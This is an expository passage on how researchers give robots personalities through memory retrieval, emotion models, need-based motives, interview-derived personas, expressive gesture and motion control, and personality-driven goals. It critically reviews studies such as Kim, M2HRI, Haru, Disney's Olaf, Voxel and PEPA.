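Haru's character card covered a manner of speaking and some likes and dislikes, but nothing like Kelly's constructs. Constructs are a sensible addition for a robot that deals with people, because they specify what the character notices in others. For example, a robot that sorts people by whether they keep promises has a reason to comment when its user comes home two hours late, while one that sorts them by whether they are fun might not mention it.

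### Finding the right memory

After a few months of conversation, a robot's memories no longer fit into a prompt, so the software has to pick a few for each turn. Most systems, including Mobi's, do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software embeds the user's latest remark and looks for stored memories with similar embeddings. A question about dinner can then bring up a remark about ramen even if the two share no words.

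Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, published the full procedure for Kim, a physical humanoid robot head whose prompt describes an ironic, friendly android. After each turn, the software stores the text as 1,536 numbers, together with the model's estimate of the user's emotion. The estimate has two parts, each from −1 to 1: valence v (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal a (calm to excited). When the user speaks again, the software fetches three times as many memories as it needs by similarity alone, and then ranks them by a combined score R:

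R = 50 · sim + S

S = (3T + 2 ln(1 + N) + 1.5L) · (1 + 0.5√(v² + a²))

The similarity, sim, runs from 0 to 1. T starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for each day since the memory was stored, stopping at 0. L also starts at 1 and stops at 0, but falls by 0.05 for each day since the software last used the memory. N is the number of times the software has retrieved the memory. The last bracket raises the score of memories from emotional moments.

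Suppose a user asks Kim what to have for dinner. A week ago she told Kim that ramen is her comfort food, and yesterday she said that her dog had died. The ramen memory has a similarity of 0.6, no emotion and no retrievals so far. Its strength S is 3 × 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.65, or about 1.9, and its total is 31.9. The dog memory is recent and sad (v = −0.8, a = −0.6), so its S is about 6.2, but its similarity is only 0.3 and its total is 21.2, so Kim suggests ramen. Similarity decides most cases, as Aschenbrenner and colleagues intended, and the other terms matter when two memories are about equally relevant.

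The formula has a few odd effects that a designer might want to fix before copying it. Aschenbrenner and colleagues meant emotional memories to resist fading, but the emotional bonus multiplies terms that all reach zero after 20 days without a retrieval. After that, the bonus raises the score of the dog's death no more than that of a remark about the weather. The count of past retrievals never fades. After 20 retrievals it permanently adds about 6 points, as much as 0.12 of similarity, and each further retrieval adds more, so a robot could keep returning to the same anecdote. The formula also scores each memory separately, so five versions of the ramen remark could fill all the available places. The software could add variety by lowering a memory's score if it resembles one already picked.

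To test whether people like being remembered, Aschenbrenner and colleagues asked participants for their name and five preferences, such as a comfort food and a disliked music genre, and entered the answers into Kim's memory by hand. A week later, 43 of them watched two videos of Kim responding to the same six prompts. In one video, Kim made generic suggestions, such as ordering some pizza. In the other, it suggested something the viewer had listed, such as ramen, and mentioned that the viewer had called it a favourite. Participants rated Kim in the personalised video as more sociable (a medium effect size of 0.60) and no more disturbing (an effect size of 0.00).

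This is decent evidence that people warm to a robot that brings up their tastes, at least on video. The study barely tested the retrieval formula, because the stored facts were few, roughly the same age and not very emotional. It also barely tested privacy concerns, because the participants had typed in the facts themselves a week earlier, and facts about things like ramen are not very sensitive. People might rate a robot differently if it brought up a divorce it had overheard them discussing. Kim's memory search also adds about 0.7 seconds to each reply, but the editors had cut the long pauses from the videos, so the ratings may not reflect this delay.

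A robot can also store conclusions instead of episodes. In Tang and colleagues' simulated kitchen, the software recorded each exchange with Ella, including her reaction to what the arm did. At the end of each day, the language model reviewed these episodes and wrote general findings into long-term memory, for instance that she likes playful distraction when she is low. This keeps the memory small and lets the robot apply what it has learned to new situations, but summaries can lose their qualifications. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can change the recorded strength of a user's preference. "Ella laughed at a joke before her exam" could become "Ella enjoys jokes under stress" and eventually "Ella loves being teased", which would be dangerous to store in a robot like Caleb.

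### How a robot gets an emotion

Appraisal theory, from psychology, is the usual basis for robot emotions. In this theory, an emotion results from evaluating an event against one's own goals and wellbeing, so the same event can produce different emotions in different people. Tang and colleagues used the language model for this evaluation. Given Ella's words and apparent mood, the arm's personality and the relevant memories, the model assessed the event's relevance, whether it was good or bad, and its possible effects. It then used this assessment to generate an emotion for the arm and choose an action.

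When Ella complained about her coming exam, Adam treated her stress as cognitive overload and suggested breaking the work into smaller tasks and having a warm drink. Bella, an empathetic character, saw distress and offered her a flower. Caleb teased her about finding another career. The three arms interpreted the problem differently before they responded. This is the best argument for an appraisal step, because a persona that only affects wording can't change how the problem is interpreted. But a language model with a good persona prompt may well make similar interpretations without a separate step, and Tang and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches.

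Mobi's emotions depend on predictions about what will happen next. A robot like this could become gloomy when its user puts on a coat, because it predicts that it will spend the afternoon alone. A robot that only appraises past events would have no reason to react yet.

*EmoACT* (Corrao, Nardelli and colleagues, 2025) generates emotions for a physical humanoid robot using affect control theory, in which emotions come from the gap between who someone is and how they believe others see them. The software represents each as three numbers from −4 to +4: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to powerful) and activity (quiet to lively). The persona sets the robot's identity. For example, a kindly storyteller has an evaluation of 3.

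The software estimates the user's impression of the robot from the user's facial expression, gaze and distance. If the user looks sad while looking at the robot, the software treats the robot as the cause and lowers the estimate. If the estimate falls below zero, the robot's emotion also turns negative. The software displays the robot's emotion as anger, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state.

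These rules are easy to inspect, so their faults are easy to find. If the user looks sad but is looking away from the robot, the software attributes the sadness to something else and raises the evaluation. But someone hurt by the robot's last remark might also look at the floor, and the software would still count this in the robot's favour. A language model could take the remark into account, but its reasons would be harder to check.

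Corrao and colleagues ran two experiments in which people made up stories with a robot. In each, participants met one version of the robot without emotions and one with them. The emotional version displayed emotions rarely in the first experiment and often in the second. How often the robot displayed emotions affected how people saw it, and appropriate displays seemed to make it appear more capable of feeling and thinking. So even a good emotion model may have little effect on how people see a robot if the robot seldom displays the emotions the model computes.

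An emotion also has to fade at a believable rate, and designers have to decide how far it should affect the robot's memories. *Sentipolis* (2026) tested both in text-based simulations, with one language model playing the characters and another scoring them. Cutting the link between emotion and memory lowered the continuity score by 1.72 points, and removing the gradual fading lowered the believability score by 1.22. But the complete system scored worse on empathy and on following social rules than the versions with a part missing. *Sentipolis* suggests this is probably because characters whose emotions persist sometimes put them ahead of good manners. People do this too, so it makes the characters more lifelike, but Dot's hospital probably wouldn't want a guide that stays upset from one visitor to the next.

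### Motives that build up

A robot with memory and emotion still only reacts. To act without a prompt from its user it needs a motive, and the most common model is a set of needs that grow over time and shrink when the robot does something about them. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) uses needs from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from physical needs such as food and rest up to relationships and beyond. The description of each need i amounts to:

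N_i[t] = N_i[t − 1] + increase_i[t] − satisfied_i[t − 1]

The last term is how much the previous action satisfied the need. A language model estimates how events affect the needs, because no formula can predict how much a short chat in a corridor will satisfy the need for company.

The software then has to turn the needs into an objective. *Machine Love* (2023) gives a simple rule for a simulated agent moving around a grid. Each need has a satisfaction level that falls by a fixed amount every step, and the agent pursues the most basic need whose level is below its threshold. It stays where it is until that need is fully met or a more basic one falls below its threshold. It remembers where it met each need so that it can go back.

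Dot, for example, could have two needs, battery charge and company, with charge as the more basic. On a quiet afternoon, its need for company would grow until it drove to the entrance and greeted people. If the battery ran low, Dot would go to its charger even if somebody wanted to chat. A designer could make Dot more extraverted by making its need for company grow faster. Dot would then approach people more often, which a prompt about being outgoing can't achieve while nobody is talking to it. The disadvantage is that a robot in need of company has a reason to keep a worried visitor talking when she only wanted directions.

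Both of these need-based systems ran in simulation, whereas Mobi has a motivation component on a physical robot and can start actions as well as respond. A later section covers a further step, using the personality itself to select a robot's goals.

### What happens without a module

To find out what memory and emotion contribute, Tang and colleagues ran Caleb through its scenes with Ella twice more, removing one component each time. In one scene, Ella comes home excited because Professor Mike has curved the exam, raising everybody's marks. The complete Caleb connects this with her earlier worries, makes a joke and dances. The version without memory has no record of Professor Mike or the exam, so it interprets the curve as some kind of social rejection and consoles her. The version without emotion understands the news but acknowledges it in a flat, procedural way.

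When Ella makes a sarcastic remark about how her exam went, the full version of Caleb recognises her disappointment. The version without memory asks what she means, and the version without emotion takes her literally.

These scenes illustrate the modules well, but they are weak evidence because Tang and colleagues present single runs without scores, and the researcher who played Ella knew what each version lacked. The memory result is still convincing, because even a highly intelligent robot could not know about Professor Mike without memory. The emotion result is less convincing, because current language models usually recognise obvious sarcasm without an emotion module. The literal reply may reflect how the researchers switched the component off more than what robots need.

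Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *M2HRI*, compared versions with and without memory more systematically, using two physical NAO robots that talk with the same person. Each robot has its own long-term memory and its own Big Five profile, with every trait set from 1 to 5. The software turns the numbers into graded adjectives, much as Serapio-García and colleagues did, and omits any trait set to the neutral 3. The memory consists of working memory for the current session, semantic memory for facts about people and things, and episodic memory for past events. A planner based on GPT-4o-mini combines the personality, the retrieved memories and a description of the robot's camera view, and returns a list of actions such as gesturing, speaking and nodding.

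The participants, 105 people recruited online, watched videos of the robots rather than meeting them. Each group of 15 saw a different comparison. The memory group watched the robots talk about a user's favourite colour, food and activities with long-term memory switched on and off. With it on, they rated the robots' awareness of preferences about 2.7 points higher on a five-point scale, and their recall about 2.5 points higher. Their ratings of naturalness rose by only about 1 point. According to Hasan and colleagues, the robots without long-term memory seemed impersonal but not broken, because working memory kept the conversation coherent.

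Five other groups judged personality. In each video, one robot had a trait set to 5 and the other had the same trait set to 1, with all other traits neutral.

| Trait | Easy to tell apart (1–5) | Consistent (1–5) | Engaging (1–5) | Viewers who identified the high-trait robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.73 | 4.53 | 4.40 | 14 of 15 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.53 | 4.13 | 3.33 | 10 of 15 |
| Extraversion | 4.47 | 4.33 | 3.40 | 14 of 15 |
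| Agreeableness | 4.47 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 13 of 15 |
| Neuroticism | 4.80 | 4.87 | 4.33 | 13 of 15 |

Viewers did well on every trait except conscientiousness, which shows more in what someone does over weeks than in how they chat. The test was fairly easy, though, because the robots were at opposite extremes and Hasan and colleagues picked a topic to bring out each trait, such as the loss of a pet for neuroticism. The high consistency ratings cover one short video. The memory comparison kept the personalities constant and included no questions about them, so the study can't show whether a robot's character changes as its memory fills up.

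Two robots with different characters also need a way to decide who speaks. Hasan and colleagues added a coordinator, a separate language model that scores how suitable each robot is to respond, based partly on its personality. Robots that score above a threshold answer in turn. When each robot decided for itself, they talked over each other, and viewers rated the coordinated version almost 3 points higher at avoiding this.

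### A persona that comes from the user

Li and colleagues compiled a persona for the physical Ameca robot from an interview with the user. The interview has five fixed questions, and the software asks a follow-up when an answer lacks detail. One question is about a project the user is proud of, and another is about whether the user jumps at an unpredictable opportunity or looks for hidden risks. The language model analyses the transcript from the viewpoints of a social psychologist, a behavioural economist and a sociologist, and produces a profile of traits, values and motives.

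The profile also contains if-then rules. For example, a sample persona of Albert Einstein includes the rule that if a scientific question seems technically complicated but is really conceptually confused, the robot should look for the simplest underlying principle. Unlike a list of adjectives, such rules make behaviour vary with the situation in a characteristic way, which fits the definition of personality that Luo and colleagues proposed.

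The aim is a robot that resembles its user. To test this, Li and colleagues had the model answer a series of tests in character, without the robot's body, and compared its answers with those of the 25 participants. On the Big Five, the profiles correlated at 0.94, against 0.39 for a generic polite assistant, and the average error fell from 1.22 points to 0.13. Agreement on social dilemmas rose from 73% to 95%. Results on general social attitudes and a cooperate-or-defect choice did not improve significantly. Participants who described themselves as cautious about losses got personas that hoarded resources in an economic game. The 0.94 correlation is very high for such a short interview, and another team should replicate it before designers rely on it.

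The participants then spent ten minutes planning something with Ameca, such as an academic conference, once with the generic assistant and once with the persona from their interview. On five-point scales, the tailored persona raised trust from 3.52 to 4.18, consistency from 3.35 to 4.32 and personal relevance from 3.08 to 4.41. These are good results, and they come from people talking to a physical robot in the same room. But the generic assistant had no access to what participants had just told Ameca about themselves in the interview. Some of the gain may come from the robot remembering those details, as with Kim and the ramen, rather than from its personality. Testing a third version, with the generic character and a summary of the interview, would separate the two effects.

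The persona stays fixed once the software has compiled it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a short interview may miss how a user's wants change over weeks or months.

### Two questionnaires and a few weeks

Lo and colleagues tested Mobi's personality with the IPIP-NEO and a Big Five test and compared the results with a human baseline. They also examined the persona model's construct validity, or whether it measures the traits it is supposed to measure. They then tested the system on ToMi, a set of short stories about who knows what. The system did better than the comparison agents on second-order beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben will look for his keys. This ability is useful in social conflicts, where a robot has to work out what one person believes about another.

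Using two personality tests guards against a real problem, since a model may score as extraverted on one test only because of how its questions are worded. If both tests give the same result, the wording probably isn't responsible. (Whether the answers predict what the robot does is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

Agreement between tests doesn't show that the personality will last. A companion robot might score 4.2 for extraversion on both tests in its first week, then spend six weeks with a quiet user and store dozens of memories of her asking it to stop talking. If it now scores 2.9 on both tests, the tests still agree, but its personality has changed. To detect this, researchers would have to give the same test before and after weeks of use, with the accumulated memories in place. Li and colleagues tested their human participants twice, two weeks apart, but they report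 only one round of answers for the robot's persona.

This matters more for a robot with modules than for one with only a prompt, because designers add modules so that experience will change the robot's behaviour. Tang and colleagues want a pet robot to develop differently with each owner. It is difficult to let the robot learn that Ella hates being teased before an exam without changing its personality from Caleb's to Bella's.

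### When memories outweigh the persona

Stored memories and the persona both reach the model as text in the prompt, and nothing guarantees that the persona will have more influence. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's preferences, such as being impatient or careful with money, and then set tasks where those preferences didn't apply. Across 105 scenarios, these memories made the models choose worse settings for their actions at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories.

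These memories acted much like the steering vectors in the previous section. They pushed the models' internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction would, so a note that the user is impatient can work like an instruction to be impatient. They also drew the models' attention away from the task. Warnings in the prompt and filters for irrelevant memories didn't fully solve the problem.

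Memories can also affect advice. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored details about a user changed the reasoning that models gave on open-ended questions, with effect sizes of roughly 0.35 to 0.98. Further training reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and sometimes made the models less capable or less helpful.

Both studies used text-only systems and examined how memories affect decisions and reasoning, not a designed character. But memories could easily affect a robot's physical actions too, because the planner in M2HRI receives memories and personality together and issues the same kind of structured commands that Dabas and colleagues tested. If a robot's memory contains a note that its user hates waiting, the designers should check how the note affects its walking speed as well as its small talk.

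## Expressing the personality in voice, face and movement

A language model playing a cheerful guide writes cheerful sentences, but the robot's software must also turn that persona into separate instructions for the loudspeaker, the face and the motors. Designers do this in three main ways. The model can output a symbol that triggers a prepared movement, it can choose or describe gestures that suit a trait, or a separate controller can learn to move like an animated character. The voice and the body often get their instructions from different programs, so they can express different things.

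### Emojis that trigger a routine

The tabletop robot Haru, for which Wang and colleagues wrote a character card in 2024, uses emojis to connect its words to its body. Professional animators had already made more than 140 short routines for it, covering things like curiosity, laughter and congratulations. A routine can combine movements of the body and eyes with animations on Haru's screens and sounds. One turn of conversation works like this:

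1. The software waits for three seconds of silence, which it takes to mean that the user has finished.
2. The language model writes a reply that contains emojis, imitating the example conversations in the character card.
3. The software splits the reply into sentences and emojis.
4. A separate emotion classifier labels each sentence with one of six emotions or as neutral. The label selects one of Haru's speaking styles, such as high-energy, sad or whiny. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.6, Haru uses its default voice.
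5. For each emoji, the software finds the routines that express the same emotion and plays one of them at random.

With this method the model needs no information about joints or motors, and Haru makes only movements that an animator has designed. But an emoji doesn't specify how big a movement should be or whether Haru should move at all, and some users complained that Haru moved too much.

The voice and movement can also clash, because the voice depends on the words of the reply and the movement depends on the emoji. Suppose the model writes "Oh no, you lost your keys again!" followed by a laughing emoji. The classifier could label the sentence as sad, and Haru would then speak in a sad voice while performing a laughing routine. The classifier was right about 88% of the time on 512 of the robot's replies, compared with 52% for the general-purpose model it replaced. Some of its errors are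 harmless, such as confusing joy with surprise, because both use the high-energy voice. Wang and colleagues didn't count how often the voice and body clashed.

### Choosing gestures to fit a trait

In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025) let the language model choose the agents' behaviour. They varied only extraversion and showed the agents on a screen as a realistic 3D man, so none of their results come from a robot.

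The researchers first compiled a list of 29 actions: 13 for the face, 12 for the body and four for the voice. Many of the actions come in pairs, based on research into how extraverted and introverted people behave. For example, the agent can smile broadly or coyly, gesture widely or narrowly, lean forward or back, and speak loudly or softly. A GPT model then described each animation clip in words, such as the right hand making a large circle before both arms rise. During a conversation, GPT-4o-mini received the personality, the situation and the list, wrote a reply, and picked actions to go with it. The researchers also chose different synthetic voices for the extraverted and introverted agents after a pilot with 15 people.

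In the first experiment, an extraverted or introverted agent talked to one with no assigned personality. They either answered personal questions to break the ice or argued over a refund and a bad review, with ten conversations for each situation. When breaking the ice, the extraverted agent averaged 91 words per reply and the introverted one 56. The extraverted agent was also more likely to gesture widely and speak fast and loudly, while the introverted agent more often looked away and spoke slowly and softly. This is a fairly easy test for the model, because the list had a label for each behaviour and the model only had to match labels to the personality.

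The situation also affected how much personality came through. A text classifier labelled 97.5% of the extraverted agent's icebreaking replies as extraverted, compared with 50% of the introverted agent's. In the refund dispute, it labelled 68% of each agent's replies as extraverted. The paper also reports a slight difference between the two agents in the dispute, which doesn't fit the identical percentages. A robot that is obviously outgoing in small talk may therefore seem much less so when handling a complaint.

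In the second experiment, 30 people watched videos of both agents and rated the extraverted one as clearly more extraverted. About 60% said they had relied mainly on the words, and only 15% to 20% mainly on nonverbal behaviour. Participants could name several nonverbal cues, and the table shows each cue's share of their choices.

| Nonverbal cue | Extraverted agent | Introverted agent |
|---|---|---|
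| Facial expression | 30.6% | 32.2% |
| Tone of voice | 22.4% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 23.5% | 24.4% |
| Gesture | 22.4% | 7.8% |
| Volume | 1.0% | 3.3% |

People rarely mentioned the introverted agent's gestures, probably because small gestures are easy to miss. This suggests that a reserved robot should show its character mostly through its face and tone of voice. But people often don't know what influenced them, and a robot's body may matter more when the robot is standing a metre away. Han and colleagues never combined an extraverted script with an introverted body, so the study can't show which one people would believe.

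A physical robot can't play an animation clip made for a virtual man, so a person or program has to work out how its joints should move. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to do this for Pepper, a physical humanoid. The model wrote code as a series of commands that each moved one joint to a given angle at a given speed. The gestures looked stiff. A language model that can describe a friendly wave may still be unable to coordinate the shoulder and elbow to produce one. The researchers then showed videos of the gestures to 250 people in five rounds of 50, collecting a thousand ratings per round, and tuned the model on the ratings after each of the first four rounds. The tuned model's gestures were more expressive, relevant and fluid.

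There is a middle course between fixed routines and writing every joint movement from scratch. Hielscher, Scaparro and Arras (2026), in *Context-Aware Generation and Modulation of Expressive Motion Behavior using Multimodal Foundation Models*, stored a library of recorded gestures as equations that a model can adjust. For each joint, the equation is:

τ²ÿ = α(β(g − y) − τẏ) + f(x)

Here y is the joint's position, ẏ its speed, ÿ its acceleration and g its target position. The part in brackets acts like a damped spring that pulls the joint towards g, with α and β setting its stiffness. The function f holds the recorded shape of the gesture, such as the swing of a wave, and x tracks how far along the gesture is. Increasing τ slows the movement. Multiplying f by 1.5 exaggerates the gesture, and multiplying it by 0.5 makes it more restrained. The arm still finishes at g because f fades out towards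 the end.

These adjustments come from the principles of cartoon animation. Another of these principles, anticipation, briefly reverses the acceleration at the start so that the arm draws back before it moves forward. The model first chooses the gestures, then describes how to perform them, as a director would guide an actor, and finally turns this description into numbers. In a study with a human-like robot, participants thought the adjusted movements fitted the situation better than unadjusted ones or sequences of simple robot commands. Hielscher and colleagues adjusted the gestures to the situation (for example, greeting a long-lost friend or someone the robot had just seen), not to a persona. A designer could add the persona to the same description, though nobody knows yet whether people would recognise the trait.

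### Learning to move like an animated character

A walking robot that exactly copied an animated character's joint angles would probably fall over, because the character has no real weight and never trips by accident. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by training a controller through trial and error. It scores each attempt and makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. *DeepMimic* (2018) showed that simulated characters could learn cartwheels and spin kicks this way when scored on how closely they imitated a reference movement.

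Disney has since applied the method to physical robots. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (Grandia, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-legged robot 66 centimetres tall. Animators designed its ways of standing and walking, along with several short emotional performances. The team then trained a controller for each of these in simulation, rewarding it for matching the animation and keeping the robot balanced. The software also disturbed the simulated robot and varied its physical properties so that the controllers would learn to recover. The physical robot switches between these controllers as a human operator directs it with two joysticks.

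The reward for a later Disney robot, the snowman Olaf, shows how closely the controller has to follow the animators. According to Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, one part of it is:

exp(−200 · d²)

Here d is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's torso and the torso in the animation. A perfect match scores 1, a 5-centimetre error about 0.61, and a 10-centimetre error 0.14. Other terms reward matching the legs and neck, and penalise jerky movements, overheating and hard footsteps. Müller and colleagues included the footstep penalty because heavy, clanking steps spoil the illusion of a living snowman. A persona prompt cannot affect details like this, which depend on the low-level controller.

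Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is using the same approach for a household robot called Voxel. Understanding Robots, a robotics publication, reported in November 2026 that the company had hired former Pixar animators to develop the character. They first chose the character's main motivation, making rooms perfectly clean, and gave the robot curves to look friendly and a large forehead to look young. They then created reference movements, such as wiggling its arms and making eye contact, which the company trained the robot to imitate. The prototype is a modified Unitree G1, a widely used humanoid.

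When Voxel walked around the stage at an event in Manhattan, the audience made the noises people make at a puppy, and the reporter was charmed too, despite a slightly annoying whirring sound. This is good evidence that animators can make a standard humanoid endearing to an interested audience for a few minutes, but not that people will still enjoy the arm wiggling after a month.

There is much less evidence that Voxel will be useful. Tuesday Labs promises that, on delivery, the robot will tidy a home to a preset standard, say where it last saw a lost item, fetch things and look after plants. The presenters barely covered these abilities at the event and didn't explain how they would train the robot to perform them. Imitating an animation teaches a robot how to carry itself, but not how to recognise a wallet or pick up a cup. T3's *I want this droid butler* notes that a human operator controls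 the robot in some of the demonstrations. Yanko Design's *Voxel the Robot Wants to Tidy Your Home Without Looking Human* (2026) reports that the reservation agreement allows the robot's capabilities to change significantly before delivery, which should begin in 2028 at an estimated price of $20,000.

### Two ways to say "I found your keys"

Suppose a household robot finds its owner's keys on a shelf in the hall, goes to tell her, and points at the shelf. Here is how an extraverted and a reserved version might deliver the same line.

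| | Extraverted robot | Reserved robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Jumps up on "found" | Nearly level, falling a little on "keys" |
| Pause before speaking | 0.2 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Gaze | On her face, with a quick look at the shelf | On the shelf, with a brief look at her face |
| Distance | Stops 0.9 metres away | Stops 1.5 metres away |
| Gesture size | Arm swings out in a wide arc before it points | Arm rises by a short path and points |

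The differences in gaze and gesture size follow the research on people that Han and colleagues used for their list. The pitches, pauses and distances are guesses that a designer would have to test with people. Both robots could use the same pointing gesture from a library like that of Hielscher and colleagues, with f multiplied by 1.5 for the extravert and 0.5 for the reserved robot. The goal g is the same, so both arms end up pointing at the shelf.

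The reserved version is harder to get right. Someone who looks away and speaks slowly and softly may be shy, but may also be sad or annoyed. In the refund dispute, Han and colleagues' introverted agent tended to avert its gaze and look subtly sad. If a robot did this while announcing that it had found the keys, its owner might think something was wrong. Designers could avoid this by ruling out sad expressions when the news is good, or by giving the reserved robot a small smile.

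### When the body contradicts the words

A cheerful voice with a still body is the simplest mismatch. It could happen to Haru whenever the model writes a happy sentence without an emoji, because the classifier still selects the high-energy voice but nothing triggers a routine. It could also happen to a robot whose arms are full. Luo and colleagues warn more generally that combining specialised models for gaze, gesture and speech can easily make a personality less consistent.

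The obvious remedy is to decide on the emotion and its intensity once, and pass both to the voice, face and body. Han and colleagues come close by having one model choose the words and actions together. But their system attaches actions to a whole utterance, not to particular words, so in a long reply the agent might throw its arms wide at the start and be standing still by the time it mentions the keys.

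Delay is another source of mismatch. If Haru's owner asks whether it has seen her keys, Haru waits three seconds to be sure she has finished, then needs more time to write its answer. In person, someone who takes that long to answer a simple question seems reluctant or unsure, however enthusiastic they sound afterwards. The delay would also hide the difference between the two robots in the table, since nobody would notice 0.2 or 0.8 seconds on top of three. Participants complained about slow replies, but Wang and colleagues don't report that anyone mistook the delays for reluctance, so the effect on perceived personality is a guess. While it waits, a robot could at least turn its head towards the speaker, since it can do that before it knows what she said.

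A robot's gaze can mislead people about what it is watching. According to TecnoAndroid's *Voxel, il robot maggiordomo che promette di trovare le tue chiavi*, Voxel's animated eyes sit near its waist and are for expression, while its cameras are higher up and include a wide-angle one that covers more of the room. If such a robot shyly looks away from its owner, she may wrongly think it has stopped watching her.

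Expressive movement can also reduce legibility, which is how reliably people can read the intended trait or intention from what the robot does. A gesture can convey the trait clearly but obscure the intention. Suppose the extraverted robot hands over the keys with a flourish. If the designer has increased the anticipation, its arm swings away from the owner before reaching towards her. In a cartoon, this makes the next movement easier to follow because the audience knows the convention and is watching from a safe distance. In a narrow hallway, the owner may step into the space that the arm seems to be leaving.

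None of these studies tested whether a persona's gestures make a robot's next movement harder to predict. Lee and colleagues cite earlier findings that pointing gestures help people understand a robot and reduce errors, whereas symbolic gestures can confuse people who lack the context. A sensible precaution would be to keep expressive gestures separate from the handover. Whatever its personality, the robot could celebrate with its arm close to its body, stop, and then hold out the keys slowly in a straight line.

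## Letting the personality choose the robot's goals

In most of the systems described so far, a person starts the interaction and the persona affects how the robot responds. But a robot in a home or office spends much of the day without a task, and its designers can use the persona to determine what it does then. A lazy robot dog might stay beside its charger, while a playful one goes to see what is happening on the next floor.

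In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a robot that works this way. It has four legs, wheels, and an arm that it used to press lift buttons in an office building with several floors. They argue that a robot without assigned tasks needs some other basis for choosing what to do, and that personality provides one in animals. For example, an exploratory animal covers more ground, while a cautious one gives up novelty for safety. They demonstrated the skills on the physical robot, but measured personality in a simulator or with test inputs.

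### From three sentences to a reward

The designers describe each personality in three sentences. According to the project page *pepa persistent*, the Lazy robot prefers to rest when it has no explicit instructions, avoids or half-finishes tasks that aren't urgent, and enjoys showing its owner affection.

The top layer, Sys3, is a large language model on a cloud server. It receives the three sentences along with the robot's battery level, abilities and memories. It uses these to write an ultimate goal and a few daily goals. For Lazy, the ultimate goal is to be an energy-efficient yet warm companion, and one daily goal is to rest when the battery falls below 40%.

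The same model also writes part of the reward, the score that the robot's planner tries to maximise:

R_total(s, a) = R_intrinsic(s, a) + R_extrinsic(s, a)

Here s is the current state and a is a possible action. R_extrinsic covers results in the world, such as reaching a room or pressing the right button. The prompts on the project page also count self-preservation as extrinsic. R_intrinsic depends on the personality, so exploring can gain a playful robot points but lose a lazy one points. Two robots with different personalities can therefore have different best actions, even in the same corridor with the same battery level.

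People still design the values behind a robot's "intrinsic" goals. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that systems like this can explore without a fixed task, but an engineered signal, such as novelty or reward, defines what counts as progress. In PEPA, people wrote the three sentences, the prompts and a list of fewer than twenty actions.

### Planning slowly, then quickly

The middle layer, Sys2, chooses the actions. Liu and colleagues first did this with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of actions before the robot moves. A language model suggests actions and predicts how each would turn out. To decide which action a to examine next, the search uses this score:

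UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q is the action's average result so far, N(s) counts all the attempts from this state, N(s, a) counts the attempts with this action, and c sets how much the search favours actions it has tried less often. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried resting 16 times, with an average of 0.6, and exploring 4 times, with an average of 0.5. Resting scores 1.03 and exploring 1.37, so the search tries exploring next. After enough rounds, it picks the action it has tried most often.

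This takes several seconds per decision, which is too slow for a moving robot. Liu and colleagues therefore collected the search's decisions and trained a small model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The small model runs on the robot and picks an action. If the action is a trip, it also picks a location and a way of getting there.

They compared this arrangement with two simpler ones that used a single language model for everything. In the table, survival is how long the simulated robot ran on the third day before its battery was empty, up to 24 hours.

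| | One large cloud model | One small on-board model | PEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the cloud per day | 320.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Seconds per decision | 25.64 | 3.54 | 0.15 |
| Average survival on day 3 | 24 hours | 2.85 hours | 24 hours |

The large model survived just as long as PEPA, so the layers help the robot decide faster but not better. That is still a good reason to use them, because 25 seconds is too long for a robot to take to decide whether to get out of the way.

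Liu and colleagues don't explain how the revised rewards reach the small model once it has been trained. The model learns from decisions made under a particular set of rewards, but the rewards change every night. The prompts suggest that new goals go into the text the planner reads.

### Revising the goals at night

The bottom layer, Sys1, carries out the actions. Each command has a time limit and a test for success, and Sys1 aborts any action that would violate a physical limit. It then records what the robot did, the state before and after, the result, and the time and energy used.

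At the end of each day, Sys3 reads these records, compares them with the personality and the current goals, and writes three to five goals for the next day. It also adjusts the reward function, for example by raising the reward for resting or adding a penalty for exploring on a low battery. The language model's weights don't change.

The Playful robot's second-day goals included a rule against exploring with less than 35% battery. After some near-failures, Sys3 raised the limit to 40% and added a forced rest after 30 minutes of exploring.

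The prompt requires the new goals to target the previous day's failures. A robot that runs out of power will therefore become more careful, but little in the prompt would make a playful robot more playful after a dull day.

### Five personalities in a simulator

Liu and colleagues considered long physical trials too expensive and risky, so they ran five personalities through three simulated days. The personalities (Lazy, Playful, Cautious, Working and Curious) differed in openness, neuroticism and conscientiousness. The simulator deducted a fixed amount of battery for each action, based on measurements of the real robot, and ended the run when the battery reached 0%.

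On the first day, all five ran out of battery. On the third day, all five lasted 24 hours and finished with 72% to 100% of their charge. Resting rose from 14.5% to 49.8% of Lazy's actions. Cautious never explored, although its goals for the third day included short trips on the same floor. Exploring fell from 29.2% to 17.1% of Playful's actions.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the robots' behaviour came to match their personalities more closely. Lazy's did, but Playful survived by becoming less playful. It had so much charge left at the end of the day that it could probably have explored more.

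Liu and colleagues also didn't test a robot without a personality. Such a robot, given a rule to recharge at 30%, would probably have survived too. The results are decent evidence that nightly revision can teach a simulated robot to manage its battery, but they don't show that personality keeps it running. The paper also doesn't report how many times the three-day test was repeated, so some of the differences may be chance.

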